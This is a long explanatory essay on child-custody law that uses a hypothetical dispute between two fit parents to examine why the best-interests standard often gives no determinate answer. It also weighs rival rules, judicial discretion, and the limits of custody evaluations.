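# Delegating decisions whose outcomes cannot be predicted or evaluated afterward

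## Custody disputes and the problem they pose

When separating parents cannot agree on where their child should live, a court decides. In most of the United States, the judge applies the best-interests standard, which requires choosing the custody arrangement that is best for the particular child. Legal scholars have argued since 1975 that this standard often does not determine an answer, at least when both parents are decent. Their argument has made custody the most fully developed example of a decision that somebody has to make even though nobody can predict which option will turn out better or establish later whether the choice was right.

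In a hypothetical custody dispute, two separating parents each want their six-year-old daughter to live mainly with them. Both are fit, meaning neither would endanger her. Parent A has done about 70% of the daily care, while Parent B has a higher income and lives near a better school.

### From fixed preferences to an open standard

*Divorce-Custody Dispositions* (Moskowitz, 1978) traces the history of custody decisions from English common law, which gave the father a nearly absolute right to his children unless he was physically or mentally unfit. The law treated this right as the counterpart of his duty to support them. American courts applied the preference for fathers less strictly, and some looked to fault instead, giving the child to the innocent spouse. The reasoning, given in an 1864 treatise, was that a person who behaves badly in one domestic relation will probably behave badly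 in another.

In Chapsky v. Wood (1881), the Kansas Supreme Court made the child's welfare the controlling consideration. A father wanted back a daughter whom he and her mother had given as a baby to an aunt. The court left the girl with her aunt and held that a parent's right to a child, unlike a property right, is not absolute. Judges later came to presume that children were better off with their mothers, rather than weigh every child's welfare individually. California kept a statutory preference for the mother of a child "of tender years" until 1970.

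For decades, judges applied the best-interests standard through rules of thumb. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Best-Interests Standard* (Singer, 2014) names two of them, the preference for mothers of young children and the presumption against a parent who had committed adultery. Both largely disappeared in the 1970s and early 1980s, as states dropped fault from divorce law and the movement for equality between the sexes discredited the maternal preference. Without these rules, a judge who might once have had to establish a past fact, such as whether a parent had committed adultery, has to predict which home will be better for a particular child in the years ahead.

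Mnookin (1975), in *Child-Custody Adjudication*, examined the best-interests standard just as it was becoming dominant. He argued mainly that the standard is indeterminate, meaning that it often does not single out one answer even when a judge applies it correctly to all the available facts. *Symposium on Child Custody Decisionmaking* (2013), in Law and Contemporary Problems, called his article the most famous ever written on the regulation of child custody.

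### Who decides

Legislatures set the test for custody but leave most of the decision to judges. The Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, a model statute discussed in *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, directs the court to follow the child's best interest and to consider "all relevant factors", including the wishes of the parents and the child. Scott and Emery (2014), in *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, similarly describe the typical state statute as a long list of factors without fixed weights. Minnesota's statute forbids the judge to rely on one factor alone. Defenders of this approach argue that families differ too much for a legislature to set the weights in advance, so a judge who has seen the particular family should set them.

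Judges were never comfortable with the task. Singer reports that they turned increasingly to psychologists and other mental-health professionals because contested cases were multiplying while the old doctrines of fault and maternal preference were disappearing. An expert evaluator now often interviews the family and advises the court. Scott and Emery think this merely hides the problem, because they believe the evaluator is no better equipped than the judge to weigh one consideration against another.

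Most separating parents settle custody without a judge's decision. Mnookin (2014), in *Child Custody Revisited*, recalls that in the California study he conducted with Eleanor Maccoby, a judge decided only 14 of 933 cases, or 1.5%. The legal test still matters to the other families, because parents bargain with a court's likely decision in mind. According to the editorial *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard*, families in which one parent is clearly more suitable have usually settled privately, so the parents who litigate tend to be about equally good or equally bad. Judges therefore see few easy cases and many like that of Parents A and B.

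### Protecting a child and settling a dispute

Courts do two different jobs under the heading of custody, and Mnookin's second main contribution was to separate them.

Courts decide custody for two purposes. The first is child protection, in which the state enforces minimum standards of parental behavior, usually in a juvenile court that hears cases of neglect. The parents' opponent is the state, which may take the child into foster care and supervise the family for years. The second is to settle private disputes between two people, typically the parents, who cannot agree on how to share responsibility for a child. The state gives them a forum, and the judge is normally no longer involved after ruling. A single case can involve both purposes, as when one parent in a divorce accuses the other of violence.

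A vague standard causes different problems in child protection cases and private custody disputes. In child protection, it gives social workers and judges too much freedom to remove children from their homes. Mnookin wanted to allow removal only where there was an immediate and substantial danger to the child's health and no reasonable way, acceptable to the parents, of protecting the child at home. In 2014 he noted with regret that no state had adopted so strict a test. In a private dispute, the family has itself asked the court to decide, and someone has to lose. The main concerns are fairness between the parents and the extra litigation that an unpredictable test may encourage.

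The distinction also explains why some custody cases are easy. People agree fairly well about what is very bad for a child. A judge needs no theory of child development to choose when only one home carries a substantial risk of serious harm in the near future. For private disputes, Mnookin proposed three rules that rely on this kind of agreement. A claimant whose conduct would endanger the child should not win custody. A "psychological parent", meaning someone the child already regards as a parent, should prevail over a claimant who is not one. Subject to those two rules, natural parents should prevail over other people.

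These rules settle many disputes, including most between a parent and a distant relative. They cannot decide between Parents A and B, because neither is dangerous, the daughter regards both as her parents, and both are her natural parents.

### Two tests for a decision

Two questions help show why custody disputes are so awkward compared with other kinds of decisions. Before the choice, can anyone forecast with reasonable confidence which option will turn out better? After the choice, can anyone establish whether it was right?

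| | Someone can score the choice afterward | Nobody can score the choice afterward |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone can forecast the better option** | A weather forecast; a chess move | Vaccinating one healthy child |
| **Nobody can forecast the better option** | Savings held before a surprise devaluation | Custody of the child of Parents A and B |

A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain has models that do better than guesswork, and knows by the following night whether it rained. A single wet day is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but over a year anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days that received that forecast.

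Chess passes both tests in a different way. A good program can reliably estimate which move offers the better chances, even though no player can see to the end of the game. The result of the game is a poor measure of a single move, since a player can find the best move and still lose. But anyone can return to the same position and play out the alternative as many times as needed. This provides the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the option that was not chosen.

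Suppose a saver keeps money in the local currency and the government unexpectedly devalues it overnight. By morning, the saver can calculate exactly how much money the choice cost, because the prices of other currencies are public. Vaccination is the reverse case. Trials on thousands of other children support a confident forecast, but if this child stays healthy, no one can say whether she would have caught the disease without the vaccine.

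The custody case fails both tests. To make the forecast, a judge would have to compare two futures for the same girl over the twelve years until she is grown, and Mnookin argued that in most cases psychological theory does not support confident predictions of that sort. The ruling can also make the prediction behind it wrong, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather. Singer gives the example of a judge who awards primary custody to the mother on the assumption that the father will visit often. The father sees the ruling as a defeat, visits less and less, and withdraws from the child's life.

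Evaluating a custody decision afterward is no easier than predicting its outcome. Suppose the judge chooses Parent A, and at eighteen the daughter is close to A, somewhat anxious, and middling at school. Whether the judge was right depends on how she would have turned out with Parent B, which nobody can observe. Other children who lived with parents like B can supply an average, but she might have turned out differently from the average. Even a judge who could see both outcomes might not be able to say which was better, because people disagree about how to weigh peace of mind against schooling.

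The inability to predict outcomes and the inability to evaluate them are both matters of degree. If Parent A became violent, everyone would agree that the placement had gone badly. It matters so much that both parents are fit because this rules out most of the outcomes that people would agree are terrible, and leaves the ones they cannot predict or rank.

### Deciding how to decide

Somebody still has to say where the child will sleep on Monday. One way forward is to stop asking which home is better and ask what procedure should settle cases of this kind. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, gave the general theory of such moves. A second-order decision is a decision about how to decide. People make one when they adopt a strategy in advance, so as to avoid an ordinary decision later or to make it less burdensome and less prone to error. Of the eight strategies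 on their list, these five bear most directly on custody:

- A rule fixes the result beforehand for all, or nearly all, of the cases it covers.
- A presumption also fixes a result, but evidence of the right kind and weight can displace it. Until such evidence turns up, the decision-maker can proceed without it.
- Delegation hands the decision to someone else.
- Small steps settle a little now and leave the larger question open. A trial arrangement for one school year would be an example.
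- Picking means deciding without reasons, for instance by tossing a coin.

The strategies differ in who does the thinking and when. A legislature can work hard at the start to write a good rule that judges can apply almost mechanically, or it can do little work itself and leave the decision to a delegate. Tossing a coin takes almost no effort before or during the decision, but it may produce too many mistakes or too much unfairness. Small steps appeal to people who fear consequences they cannot foresee, because they can be reversed. That advantage is weaker in custody, because a child who has spent a year settling into one home and school cannot simply go back to where she started.

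The main proposals for custody disputes are rival second-order decisions, and they send the daughter of Parents A and B to quite different places.

| Proposal | Strategy | What happens to the child of Parents A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-interests standard | Delegation to a judge, under a loose standard | A judge weighs A's record of care against B's income and school; either parent may win |
| Primary-caretaker rule | Presumption for the fit parent who did most of the daily care | She lives with A |
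| Approximation rule | Rule that divides time roughly as the parents shared care before | She spends about 70% of her time with A and 30% with B |
| Equal-time presumption | Presumption of equal time, which evidence can displace | She spends half her time with each, unless the evidence points elsewhere |
| Parental agreement | Delegation to the parents | She lives wherever A and B agree |
| Coin toss | Picking | Each parent has an even chance |

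Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's rough answer to how a legislature should choose among them is that rational people try to minimize the sum of decision costs and error costs. Sunstein (2023), in a later *Second-Order Decisions*, keeps the formula but warns that no simple metric covers everything that goes into it. Both versions define an error as an outcome that falls short of the best one, by whatever criterion people use to judge what is best.

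This advice is workable for many policies. A government choosing a speed limit can count the crashes. But when both parents are fit, nobody can tell how many children a custody rule sent to the wrong home, so half of the sum is unknown. Advocates of one proposal cannot refute another by pointing to its error rate. They have to argue from things that people can observe or reason about: how long and bitter the proceedings are, whether similar cases are decided the same way, how parents behave when they know the rule in advance, and who bears responsibility for the result.

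Lawmakers' wish to avoid responsibility probably explains part of current custody law. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that legislators often delegate because they cannot agree on values or want someone else to take the blame. Custody is a good example, since fathers' groups have lobbied for joint custody and women's groups have fought it. Mnookin agrees with Scott and Emery that the best-interests standard shields lawmakers from both.

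Two states once tried delegating the custody decision to the child. Ohio let children aged ten and over choose between fit parents, and Utah let them choose without any test of the parents' fitness. In a 1963 case over the Utah statute, the chief justice of the state's supreme court wrote that children over ten have "pretty good sense". A dissenting judge replied that they choose on a whim, and that the power to choose exposes them to coercion and ill-advised gifts. Moskowitz records that both states later retreated. Utah's legislature returned the decision to the judge in 1969.

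## Why the best-interests standard often gives no answer

Returning the decision to a judge, as Utah did in 1969, helps only if the judge can work out which home is better. Mnookin argued in 1975 that even a careful and fair-minded judge usually cannot do this when both parents are decent. He had similarly objected in *Foster Care* (1973) that when courts decide whether to remove neglected children from their families, the best-interests test requires case-by-case predictions that nobody can make and leaves judges too free to impose their own values.

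### What a judge would need to know

Mnookin treated a custody decision as a problem in decision theory, the formal study of how a rational person chooses when the results are uncertain. As Mnookin restated the method in 2014, such a person lists the ways things might turn out under each option, estimates how probable each outcome is, and gives each outcome a value on a common scale. The score of an option is the sum of those values, each multiplied by its probability:

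score of Parent A = (probability of outcome 1 × value of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × value of outcome 2) + …

The judge does the same for Parent B and picks the higher score. In *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, Carl Schneider reports a similar list from the political scientist Jon Elster. Elster held that a person generally has to know all the options, all their possible outcomes, and the probability and value of each outcome to be sure of a determinate answer. He thought that a judge in a custody case knows only the options, and he agreed with Mnookin that the standard usually doesn't determine which of two fit parents should get custody. He allowed that a judge may reasonably concentrate on a few plausible outcomes. The judge still needs to know their probabilities and values.

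The probabilities would have to come from a theory of how children develop. Mnookin found many competing theories of human behavior, based on radically different ideas of human nature, and no agreement that any was correct. Buss (2014), in *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?*, notes that Mnookin could cite the child psychoanalyst Anna Freud, who conceded that such theories do not reliably predict what will happen to a particular child. A theory could be right about children in general and still mislead a judge about this girl. Mnookin was arguing in 1975 from the state of psychological theory, and researchers have since tested directly how well anyone can predict individual children's lives.

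Even with a perfect theory, a judge would need facts, and Scott and Emery point out that most of family life happens in private. Parent A may know from years of watching that B took little interest in the girl, but be unable to prove it to a stranger. B may sincerely remember those years differently, and both have strong reasons to describe the past in their own favor. Custody statutes make this worse by directing attention to things like how close a parent is to the child, which is much harder to prove than who drove her to school. The judge also sees the family during the separation, when parents and children are often under so much stress that their behavior is a poor guide to how they acted before or will act later.

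The judge must also decide which values to apply. Schneider's examples include whether to prefer the child's short-term or long-term interests, and happiness or virtue. In decision theory, the values normally come from the person whose life is at stake, but a six-year-old has no settled views on these questions. Parents usually decide them for their children, and here the parents disagree. The state could adopt an official view of what is good for children, but the law professor David Chambers objected that it would simply reflect the preferences of the majority or of the judge. He preferred to rely on the child's own stated view when the child could give one.

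Mnookin doubts that the lists of factors in state statutes supply the guidance that the best-interests standard lacks. He relies on the legal scholar Katharine Bartlett, who found that these lists include every factor that could bear on a child's welfare, and that most of the factors are themselves open-ended.

When Mnookin reread his article almost forty years later, he stood by his arguments about both prediction and values. He added that none of the other contributors to the 2014 symposium disputed either one. Since the organizers had built the symposium around his article, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from a less sympathetic group. But Kimberly Emery and Robert Emery (2014) also report, in *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?*, that there is still no widely accepted definition of children's best interests.

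### Scores for Parents A and B

To illustrate both halves of the argument, suppose an evaluator scores the daughter's likely future with each parent from 0 to 100 on only two things, emotional security and achievement at school and work.

| | Emotional security | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent A** | 80 | 50 |
| **Parent B** | 60 | 75 |

A offers more security and B more achievement, so the judge has to decide how much each one counts. Call the weight on security w, which leaves 1 − w for achievement. The totals are then:

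- Parent A: 80w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 30w
- Parent B: 60w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 15w

A comes out ahead when 45w is greater than 25, which means that security must carry more than about 56% of the weight.

| Weight on security | Parent A | Parent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62 | 69 | B leads by 7 |
| 50% | 65 | 67.5 | B leads by 2.5 |
| 60% | 68 | 66 | A leads by 2 |
| 70% | 71 | 64.5 | A leads by 6.5 |
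| 80% | 74 | 63 | A leads by 11 |

Two judges could accept all of these scores and still disagree. One might weight security and achievement equally and place the girl with B, while the other might give security 70% of the weight and place her with A. Neither would have misread the evidence or misapplied the law, which requires only that they do what is best for her.

Even if everyone agrees to give security a weight of 70%, the result still depends on the forecasts. A leads by 6.5 points, and each point of security adds 0.7 of a point to the total. If the evaluator has overrated A's security by 15 points, A's total drops from 71 to 60.5 and B wins. B also wins if the evaluator has underrated B's security by 15 points, because B's total rises to 75. Achievement counts for less at this weight, so it would take an error of about 22 points in one achievement score to change the result. But two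 smaller errors can also change it, such as overrating A's security by 5 points and underrating B's by 5.

Errors of this size are easy to make, because each score summarizes guesses about probabilities. A's 80 for security might combine a 75% chance that the girl settles in well, scored at 90, with a 25% chance that she does not, scored at 50. If the true chance of her settling in is only 50%, A's security score falls to 70 and B wins by half a point. An evaluator who has met the family a few times probably could not tell a 75% chance from a 50% one.

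The numbers also depend on a choice of scale. Scott and Emery call the factors in custody cases incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement. No fact makes the advantage of B's school worth 25 points. Another evaluator could expect the same grades and the same career, think the difference twice as important, and give B 100 for achievement. With security weighted at 70%, B would then score one point higher than A. The two evaluators would recommend different homes even though they agreed on every fact about the girl's future.

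### Cases that the standard does settle

If Parent B were violent, B's scores might fall to 10 for security and 30 for achievement. A would then score higher on both and lead by at least 20 points, however the two are weighted. A 15-point error in a single score could not close that gap. This is why cases of clear danger are easy, and Mnookin never claimed they were hard.

He counted a case as easy only when just one of the claimants both knew the child well and posed no danger to her. A neglected child's case is not easy if her only alternative is a foster family she has never met, because moving her carries serious risks too.

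Buss sees some tension between Mnookin's doubts about prediction and his rule in favor of the "psychological parent", because the rule rests on a psychological theory and he had just explained how little such theories can predict. Mnookin answers, in a passage Buss quotes in part, that psychologists can fairly consistently tell a substantial relationship between parent and child from no relationship at all. This defense is plausible because the psychologists would be judging something that already exists.

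A critic could reply that a standard may fail in a few cases and still work well in most. In the scoring example, the standard can give an answer even if people don't agree on an exact weight. If every weight that reasonable people would defend lies between 60% and 90%, A wins at all of them and the disagreement doesn't change the result. The standard fails only when the defensible weights fall on both sides of the threshold, as they would if they ran from 40% to 70%, or when the forecasts are too uncertain to locate the threshold.

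Schneider thinks people agree more about custody than Mnookin supposed. He says most would accept that a child should see as much as possible of both parents, that stable contact with a primary caretaker is important, and that siblings should stay together. Newman (2003) takes a similar middle position in *Defining 'Best Interest'*. He considers the words of the standard empty but thinks the criteria courts have developed make decisions modestly predictable.

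The principle about primary caretakers favors Parent A over Parent B. B can offer more money and a better school, but Santa Clara University's *The Best Interest of the Child* leaves open whether courts should consider these advantages. Some judges have answered that question. In one case, a claimant had only a small two-room apartment in central Philadelphia, but the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1981) agreed with the trial judge that both sides were equally capable of caring for the boy. The court believed that material things matter less to a seven-year-old than love, friendship and stability.

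If every judge followed both principles, A would usually win, and the case would have an answer. But that answer would depend on the judges' own view that stability matters more than schooling, which nobody can derive from the words "best interests". If A and B had shared the daily care equally, the principle about caretakers would favor neither of them.

Schneider also questions why Mnookin asks for consensus, since democracies settle equally divisive questions by majority vote. This is a good answer to the problem of values. A legislature could pass a law that gives security 70% of the weight, and judges would have to apply it even if they disagreed, but the law would not improve anyone's forecasts.

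Mnookin's logical argument does not establish how often the standard fails, which is an empirical question. The failure rate may well be small among all separating parents and much larger among the few who ask a judge to decide.

### Why waiting does not help

Four obstacles make it hard for courts to learn from past decisions by checking how the children fared twenty years later. Better data would reduce only some of these obstacles.

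The most basic reason is that nobody ever observes how a child would have done in the other home. Even if researchers could randomly assign a thousand similar children to parents like A or parents like B, which no court would permit, they would learn only which group did better on average. That would be useful, but it would not show which children had gone to the wrong home. Suppose that half the children in each group flourish and half struggle. The choice of home may have made no difference to any of them, or every child may have had the opposite outcome in the other home. The figures would be the same in both cases.

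Results also arrive late and have many causes. By the time the daughter is thirty, her life will reflect her friends and teachers, her health, any stepparents, the job market and a good deal of luck. A large study that followed many families for decades would help a lot, because such accidents tend to even out if the groups were alike to begin with. But the results would still take decades to arrive, and families change in the meantime. Mnookin cites figures showing that 27.6% of married American women with children under eighteen were in the labor force in 1960, 44.9% in 1975 and nearly 70% in 2012. A researcher who began following children in 1975 would have had solid results about their adult lives a generation later, when parents divided work and child care quite differently.

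Then someone has to say what counts as a good result. Suppose the study finds that children like her end up slightly closer to their families with parents like A, and slightly better paid with parents like B. Weighing closeness against pay is the same problem the judge faced twenty years earlier. Researchers could survey thousands of adults about what they value in life and report the average. But Chambers's objection would apply again, because the average is only what most people prefer, and someone would still have to explain why it should govern this girl.

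The daughter's own judgment as an adult would not settle the matter, because the home she grew up in will have influenced what she cares about. Suppose she would come to put 70% of the weight on security if A raised her, and 40% if B did. If the original scores were accurate, she would conclude that A was the right choice if A had raised her (71 to 64.5), and that B was if B had (69 to 62). Either conclusion would be correct by her own values, but she would have those values because of the decision she was judging. Chambers's proposal for children who are too young to state a view has the same difficulty. He wanted judges to choose the placement that most children in a comparable position experience more positively, both at the time and in hindsight, but the children's hindsight would depend partly on where the judges had sent them.

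How serious this problem is depends on how much influence parents have. The *Foreword* (1975) to the journal issue containing Mnookin's article quotes John Stuart Mill's view that each generation is master of "the training and the entire experience" of the next, but argues that the idea of such complete adult control seems wrong about both the psychology of children and their place in society. Researchers could measure how much children adopt the outlook of the home they live in. If the effect were small, the grown daughter's opinion would deserve more trust. If it were large, no further data could establish which of the two women has the right values for judging the case.

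### No best answer, or no way to know it

Someone who calls a custody case indeterminate might mean that one home is better for the child but nobody can tell which. Or they might mean that neither home is better, because there is no correct way to weigh security against achievement. Writers on custody often fail to distinguish these claims.

Scott and Emery mostly attribute the problem to judges' ignorance. They allow that an omniscient judge might be able to assess the evidence accurately and choose the right criteria for each family, but they say that real judges cannot. Chambers goes further and says that the idea of a child's best interests, unlike distance or mass, has "no objective content". If he is right, even an omniscient judge could not know which home is better, because there would be no fact about it.

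Mnookin's argument supports the claim of ignorance more firmly than it supports Chambers. Weak theories and missing facts are reasons to think that a judge cannot find the answer. Disagreement about values is a reason to suspect that there is no answer, but it doesn't prove it. People can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as doctors once disagreed about what caused cholera. A person who believes that some ways of living really are better than others could accept all of Mnookin's premises and still hold that one home is best for this girl. The disagreement does show that a judge cannot point to a shared scale of values to justify her choice to the parent who loses.

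Imagining that the judge knows everything about both futures separates the two claims. Her problem was ignorance if she could then choose easily, but if she would still hesitate between a close and contented life and a more accomplished one, the difficulty is in weighing those values.

Her hesitation would not necessarily mean that the two lives are exactly equal. Philosophers test for exact equality by imagining a small improvement to one side. If the lives were exactly equal, a slightly nicer bedroom at B's house would make B's house the better choice. But most people who found the choice hard would surely find it just as hard after hearing about the bedroom. This suggests that the two lives are good in ways that nobody can rank precisely against each other.

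If there is a better home and the judge misses it, the child loses something, even though nobody will ever be able to identify the loss. Better research and more thorough investigation are then worthwhile until the delay and conflict harm her more than a better guess would help. If there is no better home, the judge cannot find one through another month of expert interviews, and the remaining questions are who has the authority to choose and how they should do it. Disputes between fit parents probably involve both situations. Schneider, who defends judicial discretion, concedes that nobody knows the correct result in a particular case.

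### Unequal treatment and hidden intuitions

The first of Mnookin's two objections to an indeterminate standard is that it makes courts more likely to decide like cases differently. The judge who weighs security at 50% and the judge who weighs it at 70% would send the same girl to different homes, so the result depends on which judge hears the case. According to the summary in Duke Law School's *Abstracts and Papers*, Bartlett examined statutes and recent cases and concluded that results will remain subjective and inconsistent unless the law gives explicit priority to past caretaking.

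Schneider is less troubled by judges deciding similar cases differently. Families differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which cases are alike, and a simple rule would have the opposite fault of treating different families the same. He adds that the standard exists for the child's sake. If one judge picks the mother and another picks the father in similar cases, each has made a sensible attempt to do what is best for the child, and it is not obvious that either child was wronged.

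This argument is persuasive about the children, particularly if no answer was best for them, but less so about the parents. A father who loses daily contact with his daughter because of one judge's personal view of ambition has grounds for complaint, even if she does just as well as she would have with him. In other areas of law, a person who loses something so important can usually expect the court to give a reason that would also have counted with another judge.

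The other criticism is that an open standard lets judges decide by instinct without admitting it, perhaps even to themselves. Mnookin warned in 1975 about unstated predictions and preferences, which the parties could challenge if the judge stated them. In 2014 he restated the point using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. His own analysis, which listed outcomes and probabilities, was an example of slow thinking, but he never supposed that judges worked that way. He thinks the standard encourages them to rely on their gut reaction to the two people in front of them. Some courts acknowledge the role of instinct. An Iowa appeals court wrote in 2010 that trial judges in custody disputes often "come away with a gut feeling" in favor of one parent that they may find difficult to explain.

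An intuition can be right, and an experienced judge may notice things about a parent that she could not put into words. Chess players and weather forecasters can sharpen their intuitions because they find out when they were wrong. But a custody judge hardly ever finds out, so she might hold the same mistaken belief about mothers, or about apartments, for a whole career.

Schneider replies that the critics have never shown how often judges substitute private views for public ones. He cites Mnookin's own study of the aftermath of the Supreme Court's ruling in Bellotti v. Baird (1979). The ruling entitled a minor who wanted an abortion without her parents' consent to show a judge either that she was mature enough to decide or that an abortion was in her best interest. In Massachusetts many of the judges were Catholic men who presumably opposed abortion, yet they almost never refused. This is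 good evidence that judges can put aside even strong convictions when the law clearly favors one outcome. It is weaker evidence about custody, because the law often favors neither of two fit parents, and a judge who put aside all her own views about what makes a good childhood would then have no basis for a decision.

Mnookin criticized the standard in 1975 but did not propose abolishing it for such parents. He had looked for a better rule and, in a phrase that Buss quotes, came back "from the safari with no game worth keeping". By 2014 he had changed his mind, and wrote that if he sat in a state legislature he would vote for the approximation rule.

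## Leaving the decision to a judge's case-by-case assessment

Most state legislatures have kept the best-interests standard, so where the daughter of Parents A and B lives still usually depends on a judge's assessment of her family. Carl Schneider gave the fullest defense of this arrangement in *Discretion, Rules, and Law*. He accepted much of the case against the best-interests standard but thought its critics had underestimated the faults of rules. He used "discretion" to mean a judge's freedom to decide either way after consulting all the relevant law.

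### What a judge can find out

Schneider's main argument is that nobody can foresee every family's circumstances when writing a rule. Legislators overlook some situations, and in others their rule defeats its own purpose. A judge can respond to facts that the legislators didn't think to list.

So far, the dispute between A and B has depended on A's 70% share of the care and B's income and school. At a hearing, the judge might learn that A provided most of the care only because B worked nights, and that B has since moved to a day job. She might also learn that the girl's grandmother lives on A's street and collects her from school. These facts plausibly matter to the girl, and no statute could list every fact of this kind.

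Judges say they need this latitude. Schneider cites a study in which every judge interviewed called discretion imperative. One said that with defined guidelines "you could use a computer and not bother me with the decision". Schneider admits that the courts' own view cannot settle the question, but he thinks their plea is reasonable because custody disputes involve several unusual people at once.

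He also sees discretion as a way of making better rules. Judges who decide many cases may notice patterns, and these can become principles that other judges follow. This has happened to some extent. According to Duke Law School's summary of her paper, Bartlett found that more and more jurisdictions require judges to consider who looked after the child in the past, though she called the development unfinished.

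Judges can learn only from the results they see. Schneider gives the example of a judge who regularly awards custody to alcoholics and sees the families return to court with worse problems. That judge will probably start deciding differently. Judges can therefore learn from experience to avoid disasters, but they learn much less from it about choosing between two fit parents.

### How free the judge really is

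Schneider argues that many things restrain the judge's power, which critics often describe as almost unlimited. Most state judges must stand for reselection. They share a legal training, hear criticism from colleagues and local lawyers, and save themselves work by following their own earlier rulings. Many have to explain their decisions in writing, which makes it harder to ignore a weak argument. Legislators can also easily forbid particular considerations. Under the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, judges must disregard parental conduct that does not affect the child, so an affair by Parent B would count only if it had harmed the daughter.

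Schneider also denies that custody is as exceptional as Mnookin claimed. Mnookin contrasted it with ordinary lawsuits, in which a court establishes what somebody did. Schneider points out that judges also have to make predictions when they sentence criminals or supervise the desegregation of schools. However, anyone can check the results of desegregation a few years later by counting the pupils in a school. The comparison shows that courts often make predictions, but Schneider concedes that it does not prove they should make them in custody cases.

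The right to appeal is the most obvious restraint on the judge, but it is weak. An appeals court does not hear the witnesses again, and it usually accepts the trial judge's view of who was telling the truth. Many parents cannot afford an appeal, and their child needs a settled home in the meantime. Schneider acknowledges all of this. The judge's direct impression of the parents is a large part of the case for discretion, but a higher court is least able to check it.

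The statutory lists that Bartlett criticized make review even harder. They include nearly every factor without ranking them, so judges who reach different decisions can both cite factors on the list. Scott and Emery note that some appeals courts treat too much emphasis on any single factor as an abuse of discretion. A judge who openly says that one factor decided the case may therefore be more likely to be reversed than one who mentions every factor and explains little.

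Schneider's best counterargument is that rules also leave judges much discretion. He asked supporters of the primary-caretaker rule fourteen questions, including what a court should do if the main caretaker has married a man who molested his own children. In Brooks v. Brooks (Pennsylvania, 1983), the mother had been the main caretaker from her children's births in 1969 and 1972 until June 1980, when the father took over with the help of a live-in babysitter. The court held its hearing in July 1981. A judge applying the rule would have to decide which parent was the primary caretaker, and every exception a legislature adds for hard cases requires more such judgments.

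This is a convincing reason to doubt that any rule can eliminate discretion, but a weaker reason to prefer the best-interests standard, because a rule that leaves one family in five to the judge's discretion still decides the other four cases. A's case would be one of the simple ones because her share of the care is 70%.

### The evidence parents gather

A judge gets most of the information from two parents who each want to win. Scott and Emery argue that the standard rewards parents for documenting each other's failings, because the judge has to decide who is the better parent. A's lawyer might collect evidence of every late pickup, while B's lawyer asks for A's therapy records. After the ruling, A and B will still have to agree about doctors and school holidays for another twelve years.

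Many states presume that a violent parent should not have custody, and many courts count it heavily against a parent who has turned the child against the other parent (parental alienation). Both policies have sensible aims, but judges often cannot verify accusations of violence or alienation. Scott and Emery cite reports that parents allege domestic violence in roughly 70% to 80% of contested cases, and studies that found claims of alienation in about a third of the cases that judges decide. In what they consider the most careful study, police records, witnesses, medical reports or expert testimony supported about half of the abuse claims against fathers.

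The other half may still have been true, since violence at home often leaves no record. Scott and Emery think invented claims are rare but exaggerated ones are more common, especially when a single incident during the separation comes to look like part of a pattern. Judges may mistakenly cut a decent father off from his child, or grow skeptical and disbelieve a real victim.

Schneider doubts that the best-interests standard causes much of the hostility. Divorcing parents have plenty of other reasons to fight, and their lawyers often calm them down. In one survey he cites, more than 95% of the lawyers had tried to discourage a client from seeking custody when they thought the client would lose, was being vindictive or was not the better parent. The lawyers were describing their own conduct, so the figure may be too high. But Schneider is right that the standard isn't to blame for all the pain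 of a custody dispute.

### What evaluators can tell the judge

Judges try to get around the parents' bias by appointing an expert evaluator, who typically interviews the parents and the child, gives them psychological tests, and watches them together. Surveys cited by Scott and Emery found that 84% of judges and 86% of attorneys wanted the evaluator to recommend a specific custody arrangement. Judges usually follow the recommendation. Many parents settle after reading the report, so an evaluator can in effect decide a case that never reaches a hearing.

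Whether this helps depends on how reliable and valid the evaluations are. An evaluation is reliable if another competent evaluator would reach the same conclusion about the same family. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is how well the child would do in each home.

Scott and Emery mainly attack the validity of custody evaluations. They borrow an example from two other critics, Timothy Tippins and Jeffrey Wittman, in which a child clings to his mother's leg. The evaluator concludes that the boy fears separation from her, predicts that long separations would distress him, and recommends that he live with her and not stay overnight with his father. The evaluator observed only the clinging and inferred the rest. Scott and Emery say that neither research nor clinical training equips an evaluator to derive a custody arrangement from such an observation.

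Psychological tests are little help in deciding custody. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire about personality and mental health, is scientifically valid, but Scott and Emery consider it of very limited use for custody. The Rorschach inkblot test has little or no demonstrated validity. Evaluators are not much help with disputed facts either, because studies have found that professional training makes only a small difference to how well people detect lies.

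Evaluators may also disagree with one another. Professionals are divided, for instance, over whether infants and toddlers should spend nights away from their main caretaker, so a recommendation may depend on which view the evaluator holds. This division suggests that reliability is a problem, but it does not show how often two evaluators of the same family would disagree.

The worst example is "parental alienation syndrome", a supposed disorder that the clinician Richard Gardner described in the 1980s. Gardner relied almost entirely on interviews with his own clients, who claimed to be victims of alienation, and used no statistical analysis. No later study has validated the diagnosis. Yet experienced evaluators in a survey ranked alienation as the second most important factor in custody, after a parent's active alcoholism. Courts have let experts testify about the syndrome because few jurisdictions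 apply their usual tests for scientific evidence to custody cases.

Scott and Emery are not neutral, since Scott first proposed the approximation rule and Emery co-wrote one of the critiques of custody evaluations that they cite. But it is up to the people who use these evaluations to show that the evaluations work. The fact that judges' rulings usually match the evaluators' recommendations doesn't show this, because the judges were following the recommendations.

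Evaluators can still report how a parent and child behave together, and diagnose conditions like schizophrenia or serious substance abuse. Their findings may show that a parent is unfit, but would rarely help a judge choose between two parents.

### Judges given the same case

Researchers can test judges more directly by giving many of them the same case. Their answers can reveal both bias, a systematic lean in one direction (such as a preference for mothers), and noise, unwanted variation between decisions on the same facts.

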